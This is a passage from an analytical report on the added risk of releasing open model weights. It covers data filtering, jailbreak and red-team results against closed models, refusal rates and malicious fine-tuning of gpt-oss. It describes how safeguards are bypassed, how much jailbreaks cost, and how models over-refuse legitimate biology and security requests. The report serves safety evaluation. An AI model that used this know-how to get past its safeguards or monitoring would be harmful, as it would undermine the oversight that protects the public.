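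### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* is the main test of whether this protection survives release. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and varied only the data. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a list of terms associated with hazardous biology. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A more selective filter sent flagged documents to a second program for review. This filtering added less than 1% to the computing required to train the model.

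The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so the team made two stricter versions. The first leaves out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and the second never presents the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. Their general knowledge showed no decline.

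The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid the other defences but restored none of the missing material in the filtered models.

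O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is a low barrier in absolute terms. Anyone equipped to run 100 training steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such training run costs about $50 in rented computing, if the attacker already has suitable data.

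Getting the data may be the main obstacle to restoring filtered knowledge. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they deliberately leave out the most dangerous information. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a truly hazardous collection would be even harder to assemble, but they don't know how good it would have to be. A capable group that did restore the knowledge could share the resulting model, as people already share models without refusals. But far fewer people could restore the knowledge than could run a tool that removes refusals in ten minutes, so filtering would still delay the first harmful copy and might prevent it.

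Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. The filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model much. That is reasonable for a simple fact, but less so for a long project where the hard part is knowing what to look for. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search better than novices, and that nobody had directly tested whether the same holds for large models.

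Filtering also lowers both $H_{open}$ and $H_{closed}$, because the closed version of a filtered model lacks the same knowledge. The added risk shrinks because there is less dangerous help for anyone to extract. A developer choosing between an unfiltered model behind an interface and a filtered model as a download is comparing two different models, though that may be a good choice to have. Maiwald and colleagues describe a related technique that confines the sensitive knowledge to a removable part of the network, so that one training run can produce a full version for trusted users and a reduced version for everyone else.

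### Later tests of filtering

Rathi and Radford's results support the case for filtering pretraining data. They filtered out medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, removing individual tokens rather than whole documents. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, performed only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, and filtering was ten times more robust to hostile fine-tuning than a leading method for deleting knowledge after pretraining.

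Rathi and Radford also tested whether filtered models can learn to refuse, and found that models with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. This is evidence against the common worry, which Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raised in the Financial Times, that models without dangerous material in their training could be "naive" and fail to notice malicious use. But medical questions are easy to recognise, so the experiments don't settle whether a filtered model would recognise a disguised request.

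The results for specialised biological models are less encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, trained protein models of between 8 million and 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. The larger filtered models were clearly worse at tasks involving viruses but almost unchanged on other proteins. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and performance on some other families hardly fell. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance. The computing cost rose with model size, but even the most expensive case cost only $47 to $79. In this experiment, the missing data came from a standard scientific database.

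*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that Evo 2, a genome model trained on filtered data, still held internal information that helped predict a virus's virulence. Evo 2 did 77% better at this task than a general-purpose language model. This shows that some useful signal remained, but measuring how much the filter removed would require a comparison with an unfiltered Evo 2. Casper and colleagues cite a finding that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained partly on filtered data. They add that developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to tell why some work and others fail.

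Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, challenge *Deep Ignorance*. They argue theoretically that two models can give identical answers, and so reveal identical information, yet learn at different speeds when trained further. A guarantee based only on how much information a model contains must therefore hold for whichever of these equivalent models learns fastest. They construct a mathematical example of a model that contains no information about the harmful task and still learns it in a single step.

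They then changed the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* in a way that takes little compute and leaves the models' behaviour the same, but affects how fast they learn. The table gives average accuracy on the biology test after 293 rounds of training.

| Starting model | Questions used in training | Questions held back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
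| Filtered, changed to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues' results don't quite support their inference that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance. On the held-back questions, the faster filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, although with three runs of each the difference could be chance. The training was also very short compared with the 10,000 steps in the original study, and some of the quick improvement could come from the kind of test-taking tricks that O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove. But the results do show that relearning speed under one standard attack is a poor measure of what filtering achieved, because an attacker can choose a faster attack.

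In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by suppressing the unwanted knowledge throughout pretraining. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning data as a model trained with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model's performance on medical text. This would matter a lot if it held for large models and dangerous subjects, because an attacker can't simply rent data. The experiment tested neither, and the attack by Rosati and colleagues is a good reason to try several kinds of training before relying on the figure.

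### Tampering that needs no training

Most of this research tests how much fine-tuning a safeguard can withstand. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that this test is too narrow. People who run a model themselves can also manipulate its prompts or interfere with its internal computations as it runs, which takes far fewer resources than retraining it. In the paper's experiments on three small models, these methods substantially increased harmful responses. The models included one whose developers had built safety into pretraining and one with a safeguard meant to ruin the model if anyone fine-tuned it for harm.

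A developer that measured only resistance to fine-tuning could therefore release a model believing it to be safer than it is. The finding is weaker evidence against filtering specialised knowledge, because harmful responses in such tests depend mostly on whether the model complies. O'Brien and colleagues argue that toxic language and compliance with harmful requests, unlike specialised knowledge, require no precise facts, so a model can easily acquire these tendencies even if its developer has removed the worst examples from the data. They tested models whose training data other researchers had filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They call their explanation speculation, but it fits both sets of results.

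### Why filtering suits biology better than cyber

The knowledge that matters most for biological weapons is specialised and appears in a small share of documents. A developer can remove 8% or 9% of the training data and still have a model that writes, reasons and programs about as well as one trained on all of it. The removal mainly affects biologists with legitimate questions, and a provider could give trusted users the missing material separately.

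Hacking depends much more on general skill. A model that can read a large program, work out what it does and spot a mistake has most of what it needs to find a security flaw, and it learns these skills from ordinary code. Removing articles about attacks from the training data would leave them in place. Removing enough code to weaken them would ruin the model as a programming assistant and make it less useful to people trying to repair flaws. Casper and colleagues list whether such filtering can work for hacking as an open question, because offensive and defensive skills are closely intertwined. The missing facts would also be easier to put back, since descriptions of known software flaws are public and an attacker could include them in the prompt.

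Filtering training data might remove some narrow cyber knowledge, such as the details of unusual industrial equipment. But developers have to rely mostly on refusals and on controls outside the model to prevent misuse of its general ability to find and exploit flaws. Someone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals and run the model without those controls.

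## Whether safeguards on closed models hold well enough to matter

Publishing a model's weights adds less risk if people can already get past the same model's safeguards when it is closed. A common argument holds that they can:

1. People can jailbreak every closed model.
2. Anyone determined to do serious harm can find a jailbreak or buy one.
3. A jailbroken closed model helps that person as much as an altered open copy would.
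4. Keeping the model closed therefore adds little protection.

The premises have well-informed supporters. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states: "We've discovered universal jailbreaks for every single system we've tested to date." A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a given field. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that an attacker is "unlikely to give up and walk away" after one model refuses, and will probably try others. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. They work for Anthropic, so they are reporting a weakness in their own company's products.

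*Red-Teaming & Evaluation*, a page on FAR.AI's site, summarises work from February 2025 that called the guardrails of the open model DeepSeek R1 "illusory and easily removed". The summary applied the same description to closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that customers could fine-tune. But AISI sees value in closed safeguards. It argues that strong defences on the most capable models can delay cheap and widespread misuse, which gives everyone else time to prepare.

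The argument also leaves out the provider's monitoring. In the earlier worked example, monitoring kept closed access considerably safer than open weights even after refusals and filters had failed. Closed access would add almost no safety only if jailbreaks were easy and reliable and the people using them went unnoticed.

### How hard closed models are to break

AISI describes tests of two leading systems released six months apart. On the earlier one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that unlocked answers about biological misuse. On the later one, an expert needed more than 7 hours and had to develop a new attack. AISI doesn't name the systems, and two are too few to establish an industry trend. But the tests do show that even if every model can be jailbroken, the time it takes an expert can differ by a factor of about 40.

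The effort needed to jailbreak a single model also varies by subject. Xander Davies, an AISI researcher, estimated about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*). AISI says such gaps arise because developers build some filters for one subject only, and because a strict filter against biological misuse would obstruct fewer legitimate uses.

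Hacking is harder to guard against. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI prepared its next model, GPT-5.6, more thoroughly, and reports using over 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to Penligent, a security company summarising OpenAI's account.

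FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison between providers. It tested four closed models against the same 1,500 attacks in July 2026. Of these attacks, 1,000 were random combinations of known techniques, and an experienced attacker put together the other 500. The harmful requests covered five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and hacking. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one field.

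| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks worked on Grok 4.5. Many were variations on one another, so the 385 successes don't represent 385 separate flaws. The automated grader missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted about 2% of failures as successes, so the true success count is probably higher.

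Even the weaker models did better in biology. The random attacks produced no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's attacks produced ten for the previous version of Grok but none for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI announced that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". That seems inconsistent with the full report, unless the attack worked in biology only some of the time.

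The dollar figures are useful for ranking the models, but not as estimates of what an attacker would pay. They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and they depend on the method of calculation. For a cyber jailbreak of Grok, the announcement gives $24, while one of the estimates in the full report is $206. The $14,000 is a minimum, for someone searching at random for a jailbreak that may not exist. That sum is still within the budget of the "novice" in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, who has up to $30,000.

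The zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI need similar caution. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although AISI had broken the model in six hours. OpenAI had updated its safeguards after AISI's test, which may explain part of the difference. But Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's responses and can be much more effective. In *aiXamine* (2026), a set of automated safety tests, Google's Gemini 3 scored 95 and 96 out of 100 for resistance to two kinds of fixed attack but 20 against an adaptive one. Claude 4.5 scored 96 against the same adaptive attack. FAR.AI says that its result for the two strongest models is "not a certificate of safety".

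FAR.AI had also helped test earlier versions of Anthropic's filters and OpenAI's GPT-5, so both developers may have already dealt with attacks like the ones in the comparison. Their models would still be harder to attack in practice, but the gap might be narrower for unfamiliar attacks.

Tests that only prompt the models can't show whether a closed model is safer than an open one. Two open Qwen3.5 models scored about 99 overall in *aiXamine*, slightly above Claude 4.5 at 98 and far above Gemini 3 at 70. But people who download Qwen3.5 can remove its refusals, so they don't need a jailbreak.

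### What Anthropic's filters stop, and what they cost

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of a closed model's filters. Its Constitutional Classifiers are programs that check whether a user is asking for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or the model is giving it, and block the conversation if so. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples written to match a list of rules, the "constitution".

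Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) tested four versions through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Participants looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A strategy counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to at least six of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and as a universal jailbreak if it did so for all eight.

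| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Customer requests refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Judges request and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Quick check first, slower check if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

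Participants spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final version. The single vulnerability they discovered took 30 hours to find.

The cost clearly fell, but the evidence that robustness improved is weaker than it looks. If the final version had been as easy to break as the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would have found between three and four vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between rounds, which makes the results harder to compare.

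Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the third version in the table, but experts working outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Zhu and colleagues then tested 28 jailbreaks against the latest classifier Anthropic had deployed, using 25 harmful biology prompts. The strongest, an automated attack, got past the classifier 92% to 100% of the time on all three models it protected, while most of the others almost never did.

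Anthropic's filters therefore seem to stop most attackers but not the best-equipped ones. Zhu and colleagues attribute the successful attack to a "well-resourced adversary". The attack also requires repeated attempts, each informed by earlier results, so a provider that watches for such patterns has a chance to notice it before the attacker has a finished jailbreak.

The filters also refuse legitimate requests. In a month of real traffic ending on 1 January 2026, the final version would have refused 0.05% of requests, compared with the 0.38% Anthropic published for the original 2025 system. Most of that drop is not due to the newer design, since the 2025 design in the table refused only 0.073%. These percentages also include requests that deserved refusal. The mistaken refusals probably fall mainly on chemists and biologists, so an average over all customers understates the burden on them.

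GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows a similar trade-off. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for the model's own refusals, without the surrounding filters. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most serious biology prompts, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless biology prompts, up from 1.1%.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a fixed set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This probably overstates Astra's advantage because, according to the system card, attacking programs wrote the tests specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI also expects Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive security, and is at first giving only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

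Even better filters may obstruct defenders, because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. As the blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-5.6*, "You either can write secure code, or you cannot." Strict filters can increase harm under closed access if they obstruct defenders, as they did when Hugging Face was attacked. Thezvi also mentions that someone has jailbroken Anthropic's Fable, which is another reason not to read too much into FAR.AI's zero.

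### Who can get a jailbreak, and how long it lasts

AISI's times are for experts. AISI expects a novice to need "far longer" to develop an attack like the one that took its expert over 7 hours, but doesn't say how much. Most novices would have to find a jailbreak somebody else made.

Jailbreaking the weakest closed models may be easy. The attack that took AISI's expert 10 minutes relied on an already public weakness. FAR.AI says that about fifteen minutes of web searching can turn up the components of some of its successful jailbreaks. Penligent's *Grok 4.5 Jailbreak Exposes the Limits of AI Safety Guardrails* reports that a well-known jailbreaker posted screenshots and claimed to have bypassed Grok 4.5 within hours of its release on 8 July 2026. Nobody appears to have verified the claim independently, but FAR.AI's results make it plausible.

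Someone who finds the components of a jailbreak may still not have one that works. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to be less effective, because providers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they adapted the underlying ideas instead. A novice may not know how to do that, and would not need to with an altered open model.

*Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, mentions that cells of the Islamist group Boko Haram used AI to troubleshoot explosives and trained one another in jailbreaking. If so, the least skilled member of a group may get as much help from AI as the most skilled one. This supports the second premise more strongly than any laboratory test because it concerns people who are already violent, though it doesn't show how much the AI contributed to any attack.

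Whether attackers can buy jailbreaks they can't make themselves is harder to assess. FAR.AI warns that its cost estimates are not market prices. A seller would also have trouble keeping a jailbreak working, because every customer who uses it gives the provider another chance to discover and patch it. Altered copies of open models keep working no matter how many people use them, and people give them away.

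There are few measurements of how long jailbreaks last, but providers do fix some of the flaws that testers report. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, blocks them and tests again, and it plans a round-the-clock response to new ones for Astra. FAR.AI's annual review, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, credits its disclosures with prompting fixes to GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives the usual reply to the argument from weak safeguards, which is that closed models are "not airtight either" but their developers can patch them.

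Patching one jailbreak often leaves similar ones available. After OpenAI blocked the attacks on GPT-5.6 that AISI had reported, AISI still expected further testing to uncover more like them. With GPT-5.5, a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether OpenAI's final fix worked. Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in every field except biology, so a new version doesn't necessarily fix old weaknesses. A provider also can't patch an attack it doesn't know about, so a careful attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret may be able to use it for a long time.

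Whether a short-lived jailbreak is enough for an attacker depends on the project. OpenAI thinks that someone trying to build a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help with many steps. It therefore worries more about persistent attempts than about a single answer getting past one layer of defence, and relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow people down. This approach is sensible for work that takes months, but less reassuring for hacking, where an attacker might need the model for only a few days and where AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 kept working through long tasks.

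### Whether jailbroken models give worse answers

Elaborate jailbreaks can make a model less useful, because the model has to work through the disguise as well as answer the question. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss, which researchers call the jailbreak tax, for two attacks on Claude Opus 4, released in 2025. The model's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other, so an attacker who got past the safeguards either way would have been using a much worse model.

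Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models lose less of their performance when jailbroken. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave the models five multiple-choice tests, mostly on biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a patient attacker might. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6, at its longest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%.

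That average includes many jailbreaks that Anthropic's classifier would block. Someone attacking the real product cares only about those that get through, and the losses from these vary widely:

- The strongest attack got through at least 92% of the time and cost Opus 4.6 about 2% of its score.
- The next best got through 84% of the time on two of the three protected models, with a loss of 10% to 14%.
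- Some elaborate attacks got through between 52% and 92% of the time but lost about a third of the model's ability.

The third premise is therefore close to true for an attacker with a capable model and the best jailbreak, but much less so for one with an ordinary jailbreak. A user of an open model can avoid such large losses by downloading a carefully altered copy.

Multiple-choice tests may also underestimate how much jailbreaks reduce performance on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment with a multi-step task, Zhu and colleagues found that a selection of jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average, even in a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals. Jailbreaks had already lowered scores more on tests requiring more reasoning than on tests of memory. By contrast, AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 appeared to leave the model's scores on public hacking tests intact. These results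 may be compatible, because AISI's experts developed their attacks for hacking tasks, while the jailbreaks in Anthropic's experiment came from many sources.

AISI also cautions that a model may comply without giving accurate information that a novice can use. Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the answers they obtained were correct. Jailbreak counts are therefore a limited measure of harm, but this limit applies equally to an altered open copy of the same model, so it does little to distinguish open weights from closed access.

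### Why the answer depends on the provider

AISI found that experts broke open-weight models much faster than well-defended closed ones, but about as quickly as closed models from less careful providers or in less protected subjects. Davies's talk reports that open models are about 15 times easier to compromise on average, but the cases that matter most for the argument are those where a closed model is hardly better protected than an open one.

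The differences come mostly from how much work developers put in. AISI found that a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance to attack. FAR.AI reached a similar view, noting that every weakness it found was of a known type that other developers already had defences against. FAR.AI's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* also reports that newer GPT and Claude models had become better at refusing to write harmful persuasion, while Gemini had become worse.

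The earlier worked example shows how much this could change the added risk. The figures below are again invented, and the open release causes 1.55 units of expected harm in every row. The second row is the original example. "Usual monitoring" stops half of the novices who get help and 30% of the skilled actors.

| Closed provider | Novices who get help | Skilled actors who get help | Harm if closed | Added risk of opening |
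| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong safeguards, usual monitoring | 0.1% | 30% | 0.21 | 1.34 |
| Moderate safeguards, usual monitoring | 2% | 70% | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| Weak safeguards, usual monitoring | 30% | 95% | 0.815 | 0.735 |
| Weak safeguards, no monitoring | 30% | 95% | 1.25 | 0.30 |

The argument that closed access adds little protection is nearly true only in the last row, where the provider neither stops jailbreaks nor notices them. With weak safeguards and ordinary monitoring, publishing the weights still nearly doubles the harm. The published tests are little help in determining which of these two rows describes a provider such as xAI, because they record whether a model answered, not whether the company would have caught the customer afterwards.

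The table also implies that publishing the weights adds the most risk for the developer with the best closed safeguards, because that developer gives up the most protection. A developer with poor safeguards could truthfully say that opening its model would add less risk, but only because its closed model was already dangerous.

FAR.AI warns that attackers will look for the weakest model. If Grok 4.5 can help with a particular attack as well as Claude Fable 5 can, Fable's strong safeguards may only send attackers to Grok, and publishing Fable's weights would add less risk than a study of Fable alone would suggest. But attackers who switched to Grok would still be using a service that xAI can monitor, patch and withdraw.

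## Fine-tuning for harmful tasks on private hardware and through closed services

Getting past a model's refusals gives an attacker only the abilities the model already has. Fine-tuning can remove those refusals, but it can also make the model more capable in one field by training it on problems from that field. Professional teams are much more likely than novices to have the data, expertise and money for this second kind of fine-tuning.

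Some closed providers also fine-tune their models on data that customers supply. Fine-tuning therefore contributes to the added risk only so far as people with the weights can do things on their own machines that a provider's customers can't.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, has strong training infrastructure, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

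The team made one version that refused almost no harmful requests and kept its general abilities. A second version had extra training in biology and in using a web browser, and a third had extra training in hacking. The hacking version practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, security contests where players break into a practice system to find hidden text. Testing the first version separately was a good decision because it helps show how much of any improvement came from the extra training and how much from losing the refusals.

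The researchers compared these versions with three open models from other companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals, as an upper limit on what someone could get from o3 by jailbreaking it. For hacking, they used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

The researchers chose o3 as the comparison model partly because OpenAI had already judged it to be below "High", a danger level in the company's safety policy. In biology, a model is rated High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If gpt-oss remained less capable than o3 after malicious fine-tuning, it would probably be below High too.

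The biology version did better than o3 on only one of the four main tests, by a single point.

| Test | What it asks for | Expert score | gpt-oss after biology training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tacit Knowledge | Know-how that is rarely written down (multiple choice) | 80% | One point above o3, similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Mistakes in laboratory procedures | 54% | Below o3 and the experts, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
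| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | about 20% | Below o3, above the experts, level with the other open models |
| TroubleshootingBench | Reasons why an unpublished procedure failed | set by 12 biologists with PhDs | Below o3, above the other open models |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run four more tests. On average, the biology version scored about the same as o3 on these and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

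### What the training added to a willing model

The released gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it beat the experts. Much of that gain came from willingness to answer rather than new ability, since the original zero didn't measure what the model knew. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement across the biology tests to the loss of refusals and the use of a web browser.

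Specialist training therefore seems to have added less than the headline comparison suggests. The researchers built practice problems to train the model to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, but it still fell short of the experts. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss already beat the other open models before any malicious fine-tuning. Someone who gives a browser to a copy that doesn't refuse harmful requests might get much of the benefit without the specialist training, although some of the browser's value may have come from training the model to use it.

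The researchers had no refusals to remove for hacking, because the original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests. The extra training raised its score on professional-level challenges only slightly, and the gain may have been due to chance. None of the other methods the team tried for improving its performance added more than four percentage points. In five simulated computer networks, four of them easy, every model scored 0% unless given hints.

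Repeated attempts helped, but Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They point out that making that many tries might be practical for a well-funded group searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

Most of the model's failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches. Training on a few hundred hacking challenges couldn't fix these problems in a model that OpenAI had already trained extensively to carry out long tasks. Web access didn't help much either. The version trained for hacking made no use of the browser 74% of the time, and browsing found something useful only 4% of the time.

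These results suggest that fine-tuning helps most when a model refuses a task or lacks some narrow body of knowledge, and least when it lacks general skill. This is more reassuring about weak models than about strong ones, which already have the general skill and may not refuse the hacking tasks even before fine-tuning.

### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine the experiments while it was still planning them. One was METR, a non-profit that studies the dangerous abilities of AI models. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but METR's table adds up to eight.

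The review improved the study. METR asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI replaced an early version of the test that had overestimated the models' performance and added training data that more closely resembled the test. ProtocolQA mattered because o3 had already beaten the experts on the other three biology tests in use at the time, so a model that also passed this one might have counted as High.

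METR classifies five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented. The sixth was for OpenAI to publish clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology, but it didn't disclose them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far gpt-oss or o3 was from the High threshold, although they can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests.

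METR did its review under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account of it before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the published study and a confidential draft, but says its conclusions did not change. METR considered only improvements that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and did not judge whether the company should release the weights. The review is therefore good evidence that the experiments were competent, but it is not an independent endorsement of the release.

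OpenAI's threat model excluded a case that matters particularly for open weights. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains an open model for its own work and then publishes the result. The firm might unintentionally make the model much more dangerous, and other people could build on it. A study of what one attacker can do with one budget may therefore underestimate what many people can do by improving each other's copies, as they already do with models whose refusals someone has removed.

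### What a worst case leaves unanswered

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assesses how capable a well-funded attacker could make gpt-oss (total risk) and whether that would exceed what other models already offered (marginal risk). Wallace and colleagues conclude that the marginal risk of the release was small, and in the ICLR 2026 version of the paper they call the net new harm "limited".

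Estimating the added risk would require comparing the open release of gpt-oss with the same model offered only through an interface, which the study does not do. o3 is a different model, and the version used in the biology tests did not refuse requests, whereas ordinary o3 customers would have faced refusals, filters and monitoring.

A less capable open model can cause more harm than a more capable closed one. Suppose the closed model in the earlier worked example is o3, and attackers using a fine-tuned open model are only 80% as likely to succeed as those using o3. With the same invented figures for access and monitoring, o3 would cause 0.50 units of expected harm and the open model 1.24. The open model would cause more harm because far more people get usable help from it and nobody stops them.

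The experiments also had limits that push the estimate in different directions:

- OpenAI had fairly little specialist training data and gave the model simple tools, so a determined attacker might do better.
- The team didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so it probably overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead of them.
- OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data in pretraining, and the researchers did not try putting it back.

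Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model trained on the full amount of biology data, and the two performed similarly on biology tests. They infer that restoring the data to gpt-oss may not bring an attacker quick gains, but they also list it as an untested way of making the model more dangerous. Both positions are reasonable, because a comparison between two different models can't show what more data would do for gpt-oss.

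The scores are out of date. The open models in the comparison date from 2025, and OpenAI plans to remove o3 from its API on 11 December 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. OpenAI has since announced GPT-6 Cyber, a product for security work, which is listed among the newer items on the page for its *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. Z.ai's initial caution about GLM-5.3 suggests that open models have advanced too.

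The hacking result is probably the most out of date, since newer models are better at the general skills where gpt-oss failed. Malicious fine-tuning may now add more, and the fine-tuned model may reach High. Wallace and colleagues expected this, and warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. Their method is less dated than their numbers, and a developer could repeat it for each new release.

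### Which closed models customers can train in 2026

In 2026, most of the closed models that customers can fine-tune are old or small.

| Service | Closed models that customers can train | Main restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 family, and o4-mini until October 2026 | Existing customers only, no new training after 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, GPT-5 | GPT-5 in a private preview |
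| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku, Amazon's Nova models | No other Anthropic model |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 2.5 models, possibly newer ones | Varies by model |

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. New organisations lost access on 7 May 2026, and organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. OpenAI gives no reason. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists only the GPT-4.1 family for training on example answers. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* says o4-mini was the only model available for reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at tasks.

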